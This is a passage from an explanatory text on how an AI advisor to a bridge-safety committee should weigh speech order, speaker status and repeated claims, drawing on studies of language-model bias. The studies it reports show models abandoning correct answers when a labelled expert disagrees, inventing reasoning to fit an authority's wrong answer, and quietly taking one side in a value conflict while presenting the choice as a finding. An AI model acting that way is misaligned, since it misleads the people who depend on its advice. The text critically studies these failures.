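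In a second study, 93 people judged the first set piece by piece and the second set as a whole. The averages were 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last, a difference that could be due to chance. But fewer than 50 people heard each order, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

The people who judged the evidence piece by piece also estimated how likely each piece would be if the defendant were guilty and if not. Their judgements were generally consistent with Bayes' rule applied to those estimates. People can pass this check and still show a recency effect, because they may rate the same evidence as stronger when it comes later and then apply the rule correctly to that higher rating. A language model could do the same, so an advisor that passes the consistency test in *BASIL* may still be sensitive to order.

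These experiments hold the evidence fixed, but in a meeting the first speech can influence all the others. Suzanne Weisband studied this "first advocacy" effect in 1992, in groups that met face to face and groups that talked through computers. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) cites her work for the claim that decisions in human teams often depend more on who speaks first than on who has the best information. This is possibly because the first proposal determines what the group discusses. If the works director opens by calling the bridge safe, the engineer may spend the next speech attacking the director's reasons instead of presenting the sensor data. The belief-adjustment formula can't capture this effect because its items of evidence are fixed in advance.

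### Reordering evidence and options for a model

Researchers can test a language model's sensitivity to order more cleanly than a person's, because the same model can read every version of the material without remembering the others. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) compares a language model with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function from a set of measurements. Given the same measurements in any order, the Gaussian process reaches the same final state, but the language model's final estimate could change with the order.

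In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) measured how much the order of evidence affects models' judgments of a claim. They asked models how probable a biological hypothesis was, given the results of related experiments. A typical hypothesis was that a particular drug makes a particular gene less active in one type of cancer cell. The researchers placed one strong supporting result first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten. The other nine results were neutral and always came in the same order. They did this for 256 hypotheses in each of three fields of biology.

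The effects were small. Qwen3, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, showed primacy when it answered without reasoning. Putting the strong result first instead of later multiplied the odds it gave the hypothesis by about 1.17 on average. When it reasoned before answering, the factor was only 1.05. The largest effect, 1.26, came from a version of Qwen3 that the researchers had trained to output a probability directly instead of writing one. Of the two frontier models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol showed no detectable primacy, and Claude Opus 5 gave slightly less weight to the strong result when it came first (a factor of 0.94).

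An effect of that size can still matter near the decision threshold. After the remark about damp weather, the advisor's credence in a defect was 0.39, just below the threshold of 0.40. If hearing the sensor report later instead of first raised the odds by as much as the order effect measured in Claude Opus 5, the credence would rise to 0.41 and the recommendation would change. From 0.30, the same shift would reach only 0.31. The averages may also hide larger effects that go in opposite directions in different cases. The test presented the evidence as a list of tidy summaries, without speakers or rebuttals.

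The timing of the question matters too. *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* (Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, ICLR 2026) compares updating a judgment as evidence is presented with updating it only at the end. Cekinmez and colleagues found that this timing affects position biases differently in many models than in people. A chair therefore can't assume that waiting until the end to ask will protect an AI advisor from recency bias, as it seemed to protect the people in Qiao and Lagnado's first study. Cekinmez and colleagues also found stronger biases in newer models than in their predecessors, so the small effects in the biology test don't guarantee that recent models are steady in other tasks.

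A committee also has to list its options in some order. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked three models to choose the best of two or three résumés, or the best paint colour for a child's room. They grouped the options into four levels of quality and presented each set in every possible order. The models tended to choose the first option when the options were good and a later one when they were poor. The level at which this changed varied by model. Between two résumés, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first only at the top level, while Llama 3 8B did so at the top two. GPT-4o-mini sometimes preferred the middle of three options.

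A position bias does little harm if it only breaks ties. To test whether it did more, Yin and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Suppose a model gives one colour a value of 5 and another 5.1, then adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the first colour, so it appears to have no preference between the two. At a higher temperature, it picks the colour valued at 5.1 more often across the two orders combined, which reveals its preference.

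At zero temperature, the models chose the same position at least 98% of the time in all 12 combinations of model and colour quality. With randomness, they chose one colour significantly more often in eight of the 12. So in those eight, the order had been making the models choose a colour they otherwise chose less often. All three models, including Claude 3 Haiku, are small and date from 2024, so this pattern may not hold for current ones.

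Larger models from 2025 also show position bias. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four models on 1,200 pairs of summaries each, showing every pair in both orders. When the models had to choose one summary, swapping the order changed the choice in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and in up to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Choosing at random would change it in 50% of pairs.

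### When an early speech changes the later ones

In all these tests, the experimenters rearranged finished material, but reordering the speakers in a live discussion also changes what they say. *Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025) simulated the case of a child who develops severe obsessive-compulsive symptoms soon after an infection. Doctors have long disagreed about whether an infection can cause this. GPT-4o played a paediatrician, a neurologist, a psychiatrist and a rheumatologist, who all wrote in a shared medical record. Moore and colleagues tried six orders of the three specialists, three times each, and scored the paediatrician's belief in an infectious cause from 0 to 10.

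The rheumatologist, who found an infectious cause plausible, influenced the paediatrician most when the child saw the rheumatologist early. The sceptical neurologist had the least influence. Early notes in the record also shaped later doctors' views, even when later evidence contradicted the notes. Hiding those notes weakened the effect.

However, the order also changed the evidence, because a test result appeared in the record only if a doctor had ordered the test. An early specialist could therefore produce results that everyone read afterwards, so part of the change in the paediatrician's belief may have been warranted. The experiment is also small, with 18 runs of one case on a 2024 model.

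Xu and colleagues ran a much larger test of speaking order. Each team had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The teams debated 798 multiple-choice questions, ranging from algebra problems to graduate-level science. The members spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and each read everything said so far before speaking. The team's answer was the majority answer in the last round. The stronger model spoke either first or last in every round. Xu and colleagues compared the two orders for ten pairings of seven models, using the same questions and rules.

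The researchers also asked each model every question on its own. On about 45% of the questions, the stronger and weaker models gave different answers alone and the team adopted one of those two answers. On these questions, the team adopted the stronger model's solo answer 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last.

The order affected accuracy much less than influence. Teams scored 68.8% with the stronger model first and 66.4% with it last, a difference of 2.3 points before rounding. Which side prevails affects accuracy only if one side is right, and sometimes that was the weaker model. The 21-point difference in influence also applies to less than half of the questions, so the order changed the prevailing side on roughly 9% of all questions. In either order, the teams did better than the stronger model alone, which scored 62.3%, so the weaker models evidently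 helped, though they averaged 41.3% alone.

Xu and colleagues call this a first-speaker bias, but part of the stronger model's disadvantage when it speaks last may come from being outnumbered. It speaks after two copies of the weaker model, the second of which has already read the first one's answer. A version with one weak and one strong model would help separate the two causes.

The order mattered less when the stronger model was much better than the weaker ones. For each extra percentage point of gap between their solo scores, the advantage in influence from speaking first shrank by about 0.4 points. Deference also seems to contribute to the effect. When Xu and colleagues told the stronger model to be less agreeable and had it speak last, its share of wins rose by 9.6 points and the team's accuracy rose by 1.6. When they also told the weaker models to be more agreeable, the stronger model's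 influence rose further, but the team was less accurate than without that instruction. Most of the seven models are small or old by late 2026 standards, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Scout, and the most capable was a preview of Gemini 3 Flash.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, found the opposite pattern in a different kind of debate. In their main experiment, ten copies of a model answered a question independently. Each copy then read the finished answers and answered again. Zhang and colleagues changed only the positions of the finished answers. Putting the correct ones last raised accuracy, as these results for questions about geometric shapes show:

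| Model | Accuracy with the usual order | Accuracy with correct answers last |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25.2% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.8% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.2% | 89.6% |
| Qwen-Plus | 65.2% | 69.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 79.6% | 81.6% |

One sentence in the paper names "Truth First" as the best arrangement, but the rest of the paper contradicts this. The gains varied widely. DeepSeek's 7B model and Qwen-Plus started at the same accuracy, but DeepSeek's model gained 24 points and Qwen-Plus gained only 4. Most of the models are small and all are now old, so the large gains may not carry over to a current advisor.

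In another test, Zhang and colleagues collected 40 correct and 40 incorrect answers to the same question. When the 40 correct answers came first, adding about 20 incorrect ones was enough to reverse half the outcomes. Later answers carried more weight whether they were right or wrong.

The findings are compatible because the two experiments change different things. Suppose the engineer, the director and a committee member each write a statement about the bridge before the meeting. Moving the engineer's statement to the end doesn't change the wording of any statement, so any change in the reader's judgement comes from position alone. Zhang and colleagues found that their models gave more weight to later texts.

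Now suppose the three speak in turn, and the engineer goes first. The director has to respond to the sensor reading, and the committee member may drop a planned speech about traffic. The engineer's speech is now furthest from the end of the transcript, but the sensor reading influences every speech after it. Xu and colleagues draw the same distinction between reordering finished viewpoints and reordering live speakers. In their debates, this influence on other speakers could have outweighed any extra attention that the models gave to the latest speech. That is an inference, because neither experiment measured both effects with the same models and questions.

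When an AI advisor reads a meeting's transcript, the first speaker may already have influenced what the others said, and the advisor may then give extra weight to the last speech. These two effects could partly cancel out or reinforce each other. If the same person opens and closes the discussion, as chairs often do, both could favour that person.

### Why position might matter inside a model

Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to add information from other words to their representation of each word. As MIT News explains, engineers often restrict attention with a causal mask, so that this information comes only from earlier words. A speech in a transcript can therefore influence how the model represents later speeches, but not earlier ones.

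A simplified calculation shows how this could favour early material. It assumes that there are four speeches and two layers, and that each position attends equally to itself and every earlier position, as the mask allows. After the first layer, the first position holds only speech one, the second holds an average of speeches one and two, the third an average of speeches one to three, and the fourth an average of all four. In the second layer, the final position averages all four positions. The first speech makes up 52% of the result, the second 27%, the third 15% and the last 6%.

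Real models spread their attention unevenly. They also use positional encodings, signals that indicate where each word is in the text, and some of these favour nearby words. Those encodings tend to give later speeches more weight, because the model produces its answer at the end of the text.

Training may also explain why models best recall the beginning and end of a text. A model learns by predicting the next word, which often depends on the last few words, so training rewards the recall of recent material. Other predictions depend on material from anywhere in the text, and experiments with simple memory tasks suggest that learning to make them produces primacy, or better recall of early material. Left-to-right processing and "attention sinks", early positions that attract attention whatever they contain, appear to contribute.

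*Beyond Semantics* (2025) tested recall using text with almost no meaning. The researchers repeated one word-piece many times among random ones, then measured which of its earlier continuations a model expected next. Models favoured continuations from some positions over others, and the pattern differed from model to model. Position biases appeared both in transformers and in state-space models, which pass forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention. A causal mask on attention therefore can't be the only source of such biases. Disabling the attention heads in transformers that specialise in copying earlier patterns made recall in sequence worse. This is good evidence that those heads carry out the recall, but weaker evidence about why a model favours one end of the text.

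The bias can also change with the length of the text. Many studies have found that models use information in the middle of a long text less well than information at either end, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". But studies of long texts have not consistently replicated this pattern, according to *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025). In that paper's own results, the biases shift as the text approaches the maximum length a model can take in. An advisor might therefore have a different bias late in a long meeting than at the start.

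These mechanisms help explain how well a model finds and reuses information, but they don't yet explain why its recommendation changes. An advisor may be able to repeat every speech accurately and still weigh them badly. The causal mask alone can't explain the order effects either, because they changed while the mask stayed the same. Qwen3's primacy effect fell sharply when it reasoned before answering, and the models in *Fragile Preferences* switched from favouring early options to favouring later ones as the quality of the options fell. A committee that wants to know how speech order affects its advisor has to test that advisor on questions like its own, with the timing it intends to use.

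## When should a speaker's status count?

When the works director tells the committee that the bridge is safe, the director's title can properly affect the advisor's recommendation in two ways. It may be evidence that the director is reliable on the question, which bears on the advisor's credence. It may also carry the authority to set the committee's aims or rules, which bears on the decision threshold. Often a title does neither. A famous surgeon on the committee, for example, has no special knowledge of steel or special right to decide what the city should spend on it, so the advisor should treat the surgeon's remarks about the bridge like anyone else's.

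Suppose the engineer's sensor reading has put the advisor's credence in a defect at 0.56, and the city's rules let the director decide how heavily lost trade should count. If the director raises the harm of closing a sound bridge from 2 to 4, the threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.57 (4/7), and the advisor should switch from "close it" to "keep it open". As with the free bus shuttle, only the threshold has changed. The credence should stay at 0.56 because the director's decision is not evidence about the bridge's condition. An advisor that lowered its credence to suit the new instruction would hide a 56% chance of a serious defect from the people who have to accept the risk.

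### Titles, track records and checkable arguments

Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a layperson can decide which of several rival experts to believe, and lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them (including formal credentials), the experts' own interests and biases, and their track records.

A credential is second-hand evidence, because it shows that an institution once judged that the holder met a standard. Everyone who met that standard has the same credential, whereas a track record shows how well this person's own judgements matched what turned out to be true.

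For example, suppose half of the city's licensed engineers judge bridges correctly 90% of the time and the other half only 60% of the time, whether the bridge is sound or defective. If the advisor has only the speaker's licence to go on, it should expect 75% accuracy. When the speaker calls the bridge defective, the likelihood ratio is 3 (0.75/0.25), and the advisor's credence rises from 0.30 to 0.56. Now suppose the advisor also has the results of ten of the speaker's earlier judgements. If nine were right, the speaker is very probably one of the better engineers, so the ratio is about 6.8 and the credence rises to 0.74. If only five were right, the ratio is about 1.5 and the credence rises to 0.39, just below the original threshold of 0.40. The advisor should therefore recommend closing the bridge in the first case and keeping it open in the second, even though the speaker has the same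 licence in both.

A speaker's track record can mislead if the questions were easy. In a city where 95% of bridges are sound, a director who called every bridge safe would be right 95% of the time, but the advisor would learn nothing about a particular bridge from the director's opinion. Committees also rarely keep records of who was right, so an advisor will often know only the speaker's title.

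An advisor has some reason to be wary of titles even when real experts hold them. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, and that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices. This evidence gives more reason to doubt a director's hunch about the next ten years than an engineer's reading of a familiar instrument.

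Laypeople rely on credentials partly because they can't judge the issue themselves. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* explains that Goldman and later writers chose to assess experts' reliability because experts' training gives them such an advantage over laypeople on the issue itself. An AI advisor is sometimes better placed than a layperson to judge the issue because it may be able to follow the engineering.

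A speaker's credential adds less when the advisor can check the evidence itself. Suppose someone tells the committee that the sensor gave a warning, but the advisor can't see the sensor's log. If the speaker is an engineer who reverses such readings 2% of the time, the report raises the advisor's credence to 0.55. If the speaker is a volunteer who reverses them 30% of the time, the credence rises only to 0.38 and the bridge should stay open. Once the advisor has the log, the credence is 0.56 whoever provided it, because the speaker's competence mattered only as a guide to what the sensor showed.

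The advisor can rarely check every part of an argument. The log doesn't include the engineer's reasons for choosing that sensor, or anything the engineer noticed under the deck but didn't mention. The advisor has to rely on the speaker for those parts, so the speaker's competence still counts there.

*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) cites a 1951 study by Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss for the finding that people give a statement more weight when it comes from a high-status source, even if the content is identical. According to status characteristics theory, from sociology, group members form expectations of one another's competence from attributes such as occupation, and those expectations influence the group even when the attribute has nothing to do with the task. Language models learn from text that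 people wrote, so they may learn the same habit.

### Adding an expert label to the same disagreement

Tang and Lin designed their experiment to separate the effect of a disagreement from the effect of the label on its source. They used 1,989 yes-or-no questions (890 on medicine, 299 on science and 800 on contracts), each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. A model answered each question, then reconsidered its answer in a second pass with the same excerpt available.

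The second pass had three versions. In the first, nobody disagreed and the model thought again. In the second, the researchers told it that another AI assistant had given the opposite answer. In the third, they added that this assistant specialised in the field. The other assistant gave no reasons in either case.

All five main models lost accuracy after the specialist disagreed, with drops of 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points. The table also includes four newer models, which answered up to 250 questions with somewhat different prompts. Arrows run from the result with an anonymous assistant to the result with a specialist. The other columns are for the specialist only.

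| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | How many times likelier it was to revise a wrong answer | Break-even ratio | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.0% → 16.9% | 28.2% | 1.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.0% → 23.3% | 26.1% | 1.1 | 5.8 | −16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.6% → 10.2% | 22.6% | 2.2 | 8.7 | −6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1% → 15.5% | 62.0% | 4.0 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
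| Mistral 7B | 8.0% → 11.4% | 65.6% | 5.8 | 7.1 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.8% → 12.6% | 22.2% | 1.8 | 8.3 | −8.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 4.0% → 7.1% | 16.0% | 2.3 | 9.0 | −4.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3.0% → 4.4% | 13.0% | 2.9 | 8.8 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.8% → 1.4% | 14.8% | 11.0 | 8.3 | +0.4 |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the only model selective enough to pass the break-even ratio. It changed just seven answers, four for the better and three for the worse, so its score could easily be luck. It also left 85% of its mistakes uncorrected. This result is better evidence that the model resists pressure to change its answers than that it can identify when a specialist is right.

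Disagreement caused some of the errors even without the specialist label. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned 5.7% of its right answers when it reconsidered them on its own and 22.0% when an anonymous assistant disagreed, and the specialist label added little. For GPT-4o-mini, the label lowered accuracy by a further 5.2 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its answers less often when the specialist disagreed and ended up more accurate than with the anonymous assistant. Tang and Lin suggest that the mention of a specialist may have prompted it to reread the excerpt.

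The filler text in these prompts varied slightly along with the label, so Tang and Lin ran a stricter comparison in which both sources gave the same two-sentence argument and only the sentence describing the source differed. The expert label still raised reversals by 4.4 to 5.6 points in GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The increases in the four newer models were 1.2 to 2.4 points. None of these was clearly different from chance in the main test for each model, but the pooled increase of 2.0 points was. Accuracy fell in all seven models, though only GPT-4o-mini's loss was too large to attribute to chance.

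Tang and Lin acknowledge that a Bayesian should respond to the label if it carries information about reliability. In their main experiment it carried none, because the specialist always disagreed with the model, whether the model was right or wrong. The break-even ratio applies to this kind of uninformative disagreement.

A real specialist would disagree with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Suppose a specialist is right 90% of the time, GPT-4o-mini is right 87% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The specialist would contradict a right answer on 8.7% of questions and a wrong one on 11.7%. If GPT-4o-mini reversed itself at the rates in the table, it would gain about 1.8 points of accuracy instead of losing 11. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models follow a label even when they have no reason to trust it, but it doesn't show that listening to real specialists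 makes them less accurate.

Claude Sonnet 4 also responded oddly to descriptions of the specialist. Adding "but they may be wrong", which is true of any source, cut its reversals from 7.8% to 1.4%, while adding that the specialist had answered similar questions correctly in the past raised them only to 8.8%. By Goldman's standards, the good record is much more informative than the warning. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded more sensibly. The warning made almost no difference to its reversals, and the good record nearly doubled them, from 4.6% to 9.0%.

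When the specialist gave no argument, telling models to revise only if the excerpt supported the change cut harmful revisions from 171 to 76 across three models and mostly preserved the useful corrections. The instruction helped less when the specialist gave an argument. Claude Sonnet 4 still moved to the wrong answer 20.2% of the time when the specialist argued for that answer, compared with 24.7% without the instruction.

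### More rank, more influence

*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) varied the speaker's rank over four levels, whereas Tang and Lin's label was either present or absent. Eleven models answered algebra problems and exam questions in law and medicine, each with a line stating which answer a certain person favoured. The person might be a high-school student or a professor, or a first-year medical student or a board-certified physician. Higher-ranked people generally influenced the models more, whether the answer they favoured was right or wrong.

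One small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% of a set of medical questions correctly without any hint. A wrong hint from a first-year student lowered its accuracy by 2 points, while the same hint from a physician lowered it by 36 points and made the model more confident in its wrong answers. A right hint from the physician raised its accuracy by 38 points. On these averages, following the physician improves accuracy if the physician is right at least about half the time. Physicians should easily meet that standard, so a model that gets nearly half the questions wrong has good reason to defer to them.

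The algebra results look worse, because the models were most easily swayed there even though anyone can check an algebra answer. But the models had little opportunity to check, because Mammen and colleagues took each answer directly from the model's probabilities for the option letters, without letting it write out any working. For the same reason, the finding that models built for reasoning were just as susceptible is weak evidence of how they behave when they do reason.

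Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, looked for where inside a model a physician's wrong hint displaces the right answer. A model processes text in a series of steps called layers, and researchers can estimate which answer it would give if it stopped after any one of them. In Gemma 2 9B, the physician's hint had no measurable effect until a late layer, where the probability of the right answer fell sharply and the hinted answer overtook it. The same hint from someone junior did not overtake the right answer.

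The researchers also trained small classifiers, using questions without a hint, to read the right answer from the model's internal signals. They tested the classifiers on questions where the physician's hint had changed Gemma's answer. Accuracy fell from over 90% to about 5% after the late layer, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Joswin and colleagues conclude that the hint erases the right answer from the model.

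One of the paper's examples gives some reason to doubt this. A man with type 1 diabetes has gone three days without insulin, and the question is what a urine test would show. Gemma reasoned correctly that bicarbonate would be low, with and without the hint, but with the hint it then chose the physician's option, which listed bicarbonate as high. The right answer was evidently still available when the model wrote its reasoning. A classifier trained only on questions without hints could miss that answer if the model had stored it in another form.

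A committee can catch that sort of failure by checking whether the recommendation follows from the reasons. In other cases the model invented reasons to fit the physician's answer, and these are much harder to spot. The problem may also be hard to remove. Adding the hint's internal signal for a particular question reproduced 63% to 82% of the changed answers, but the average signal across questions worked no better than a random one. Developers may therefore be unable to reduce deference with a single adjustment, although Mammen and colleagues reported some success by subtracting a signal based on expert writing style.

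### Status in a conversation

Vijjini and colleagues tested whether rank affects persuasion by having six models play both sides of conversations between people of unequal rank, such as a school principal and a teacher. One person tried to change the other's mind, and GPT-5 judged whether the attempt had succeeded. Attempts succeeded 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points more often when the persuader had the higher rank. With GPT-5 in both parts, the success rate rose from 15.7% to 18.2%. The models wrote everything after the opening turns, so the gap may partly reflect better arguments written for the senior characters rather than deference to their rank.

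A title can also change how its holder behaves. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model discuss for 12 turns which of two texts was better, a question with no agreed answer. One copy played a member of the general public and the other had a title. With GPT-4o on one set of texts, agreement with the titled speaker's first choice rose by 2 or 3 points when the title meant formal office, such as judge or foreman, and by 7 or 8 points when it suggested expertise or personal respect, such as specialist or mentor. The other speaker did not follow when the titled speaker stayed neutral.

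Choi and colleagues then took discussions between two members of the public and changed only the second speaker's role name. GPT-4o's speakers had agreed at the start on 91% of the text pairs. When the second speaker became a judge, they agreed on 54%. The researchers conclude that titled speakers prevail because they hold their position while others give way. The evidence that titled speakers hold firm is good, but the evidence that others give way because of the title is weaker, since agreement between two untitled speakers also rose, from 91% to 99%. An instruction telling a committee's AI advisor that it is "an expert" could therefore make it less willing to change its recommendation, however good the argument.

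Status doesn't always add the same weight, so a committee can't simply subtract it. In *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict*, Lee (2026) tested this with six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. A professor and a student each claimed that the other had struck first. One had a bruise and a medical report, and the other claimed a broken foot but had no documents. When the student had the report, GPT-5.6 Terra offered protective advice to the student alone in 130 of 200 runs. When the professor had it, the model advised both of them in 196 of 199 usable runs. Claude Sonnet 5 usually advised both, but when it favoured one, it almost always chose the person with the report, whether that was the professor or the student.

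In another of Lee's cases, two people had the same eye injury and blamed each other. When the case didn't mention occupations, every model blamed both equally in all 200 runs. When one person was a surgeon and the other a painter, three models usually blamed the painter, while the other three almost always still blamed both equally. A fixed correction for status would overcorrect some models and undercorrect others. A committee would learn more by giving its own advisor the same case with the occupations swapped.

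### Who may set the committee's aims?

These experiments mostly concern what a model should believe or whose account it should favour. Committee members also disagree about priorities. One member may give priority to the people who walk under the bridge and another to the shops that depend on it, and sensor data can't settle that disagreement. Rank is a good reason to adopt a member's priorities only if the group's rules give that member the right to set them.

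In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how 26 models handle several users of unequal authority. In one task, a chief executive might order a halt to work on a new AI model while an engineer asks to continue and to post updates on a personal blog. The model had to list the instructions it would follow, giving priority to the higher authority when they conflicted. Its score, out of 100, fell if it accepted an instruction it should have refused or refused one it should have accepted. Scores ranged from 14.8 for Llama 3 8B to 97.3 for Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models did not always do better, as GPT-5.1 scored 94.5 and GPT-5.2 only 57.1.

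Conflict between users also made most models worse at carrying out instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements in 94.2% of cases when the users agreed and 86.8% when they conflicted. Training may be part of the cause. Yang and colleagues point out that the usual training format has a single "user" role, so in their tests everyone's requests had to share it, with names attached.

The benchmark gave each person an authority level from 1 to 10, but real committees don't rank their members this way. Yang and colleagues say that authority should come from an explicit policy that others can audit, and warn that relying on seniority alone could reinforce existing imbalances of power. For the bridge committee, the policy might state that the council sets the acceptable risk and the director sets the maintenance budget. It should not let anyone settle the condition of the steel by instruction.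 A model that sides with the higher-ranked person is correct in this benchmark, but doing so would be a serious fault in a dispute about facts.

Sometimes nobody has the authority to settle a disagreement. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models pairs of opposing roles with equal standing. A model might be assigned to be both risk-seeking and risk-averse, or both a buyer and a seller, and then be asked an ordinary question, such as whether to bet a day's income on a horse race.

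The models raised the conflict in 96% of answers when the researchers asked directly whether the two roles were compatible, but half of their answers to ordinary questions never mentioned it. In 45% of answers the model took one side. Another 30% looked like compromises, but about a third of those leaned towards one role. When the roles were buyer and seller, 62% of the apparent compromises favoured the buyer. Changing how the prompt combined the two roles affected the outcome far more than simply rewording it did.

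The model itself held these roles, so a model might behave differently when the conflict is between two people in a transcript. An advisor could still choose between the pedestrians and the shopkeepers, present its choice as a finding about the bridge, and leave the committee's members unaware that it had made a value judgment for them.

### Conditional recommendations

One remedy is for the advisor to make a conditional recommendation of the form "if you value X, then Y." After the remark about damp weather, the advisor's credence in a defect is 0.39, or odds of about 9 to 14, so the threshold formula gives a ratio of 14/9, or about 1.6. The advisor can say, "If you think a missed defect is more than 1.6 times as bad as an unnecessary closure, I recommend closing the bridge. Otherwise, I recommend keeping it open." Members who disagree about pedestrians and shops can then debate whether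 a missed defect is that much worse, without having to accept the advisor's view.

One objection is that this leaves the committee without advice. The members already knew they disagreed and wanted help deciding. A cautious advisor could also attach conditions to everything and never commit itself. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025), a study of questions that divide people, concedes that neutrality is not always the right response. Its example is that developers may want a model to take a definite position on drinking alcohol, because it is legal in some countries and not in others. Similarly, a committee that has adopted a rule wants its advisor to apply that rule, even if some members still dislike it.

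How the chair asks a question may determine whether the AI advisor takes a side. Radharapu and colleagues tested five models that are now old and found them mostly neutral when they answered divisive questions directly and had an explicit neutral option. The models took sides much more often when they compared two written answers or judged a debate, even though they could declare a tie. Without an explicit neutral option, GPT-4o often picked a side even when answering directly. A chair who asks only "which side is right?" may therefore get a firm answer to a question of values that the committee did not mean to delegate.

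The objection is strong against an advisor that stops at "it depends", but a conditional recommendation can include a definite one. The committee has agreed on harms of 3 and 2, so a missed defect counts as 1.5 times as bad. The advisor can say: "On the weights you agreed, keep the bridge open. If you decide that a missed defect is more than 1.6 times as bad, close it." This gives the committee an option to adopt and shows how little its values would have to change to reverse the advice. If the members haven't agreed on any weights, the advisor should ask them to agree on them first, by a vote if necessary, because any single recommendation would otherwise depend on weights the advisor had chosen.

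The advisor also does not need to attach conditions to its recommendation when every member's view leads to the same option. At a credence of 0.56, closing is better unless an unnecessary closure is at least about 1.3 times as bad as a missed defect. If all the members think a missed defect is worse but disagree about how much worse, the advisor should simply recommend closing the bridge.

The condition should concern what the committee values, not the facts it asked the advisor to judge. "If the steel is sound, keep the bridge open" is true but useless, because the committee needs to know how likely the steel is to be sound.

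## Does a claim gain support when it is repeated or more people make it?

The committee member's story about the bus driver appears three times in the transcript. If three members had each heard the same thing from a different driver, the transcript would also contain three reports, but the advisor would have learned much more. Agreement is good evidence when the people who agree could have been wrong independently of each other. When they share a source or a cause of error, their reports are dependent and together provide less evidence than the same number of independent reports.

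### Independent witnesses

The classic argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose the members of a group vote on a yes-or-no question, each is right with the same probability, and their errors are independent. If that probability is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each member is right 65% of the time, the majority is right 72% of the time in a group of three, 85% in a group of 11, and almost always in a group of 101. If members are right less than half the time, the majority is less likely to be right as the group grows.

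Members' reports are independent here if, for someone who already knows whether the bridge is defective, learning one report doesn't help predict the others. Two engineers who inspect the bridge on different days with different instruments will often agree because they are looking at the same bridge. Their reports are still independent if a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely.

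If reports are independent, the advisor can apply Bayes' rule once per report. Suppose group members report whether a bridge is defective or sound, and each is right 65% of the time in either case. Each report of a defect multiplies the odds of a defect by 65/35, or about 1.86, and each report that the bridge is sound divides them by the same number. Opposing reports cancel, so only the difference between the number of reports on each side matters. Three reports to none change the odds as much as 103 to 100, but an advisor that went by the percentage of speakers on each side would treat the first as much stronger evidence.

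The theorem applies only to questions with a right answer. A vote on how to weigh the two mistakes shows what the committee wants, even if every member got their view from the same newspaper.

### What three reports of a defect are worth

Suppose an advisor starts with a credence of 0.30 that the bridge is defective. Three members, each right 65% of the time, then say that it is. One report raises the advisor's credence to 0.44. If the three reports are independent, each multiplies the odds by 1.86, and the credence reaches 0.73. But if two of the members are only reading out the first member's email, the credence should stay at 0.44, because they would have read out the same words whether the email was right or wrong.

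Many real cases fall in between. Imagine that all three members asked the same technician, who is right about bridges 75% of the time, and that each of them has a 20% chance of remembering the answer the wrong way round. Each member is still right 65% of the time (0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20). The probability that all three report a defect is:

if the bridge is defective: 0.75 × 0.80³ + 0.25 × 0.20³ = 0.386

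if the bridge is sound: 0.25 × 0.80³ + 0.75 × 0.20³ = 0.134

The likelihood ratio is about 2.9, which raises the credence to 0.55.

| How the three reports are related | Number of independent reports they are worth | Credence in a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one report | 1 | 0.44 |
| Same technician, separate slips of memory | 1.7 | 0.55 |
| Independent | 3 | 0.73 |

All three results are above the 0.40 threshold, so the advisor should recommend closing the bridge in every case. But only the copies leave the credence close to the threshold. If each report were right 60% of the time instead of 65%, three copies would raise the credence only to 0.39, so the advisor should recommend keeping the bridge open. Three independent reports would still raise it to 0.59.

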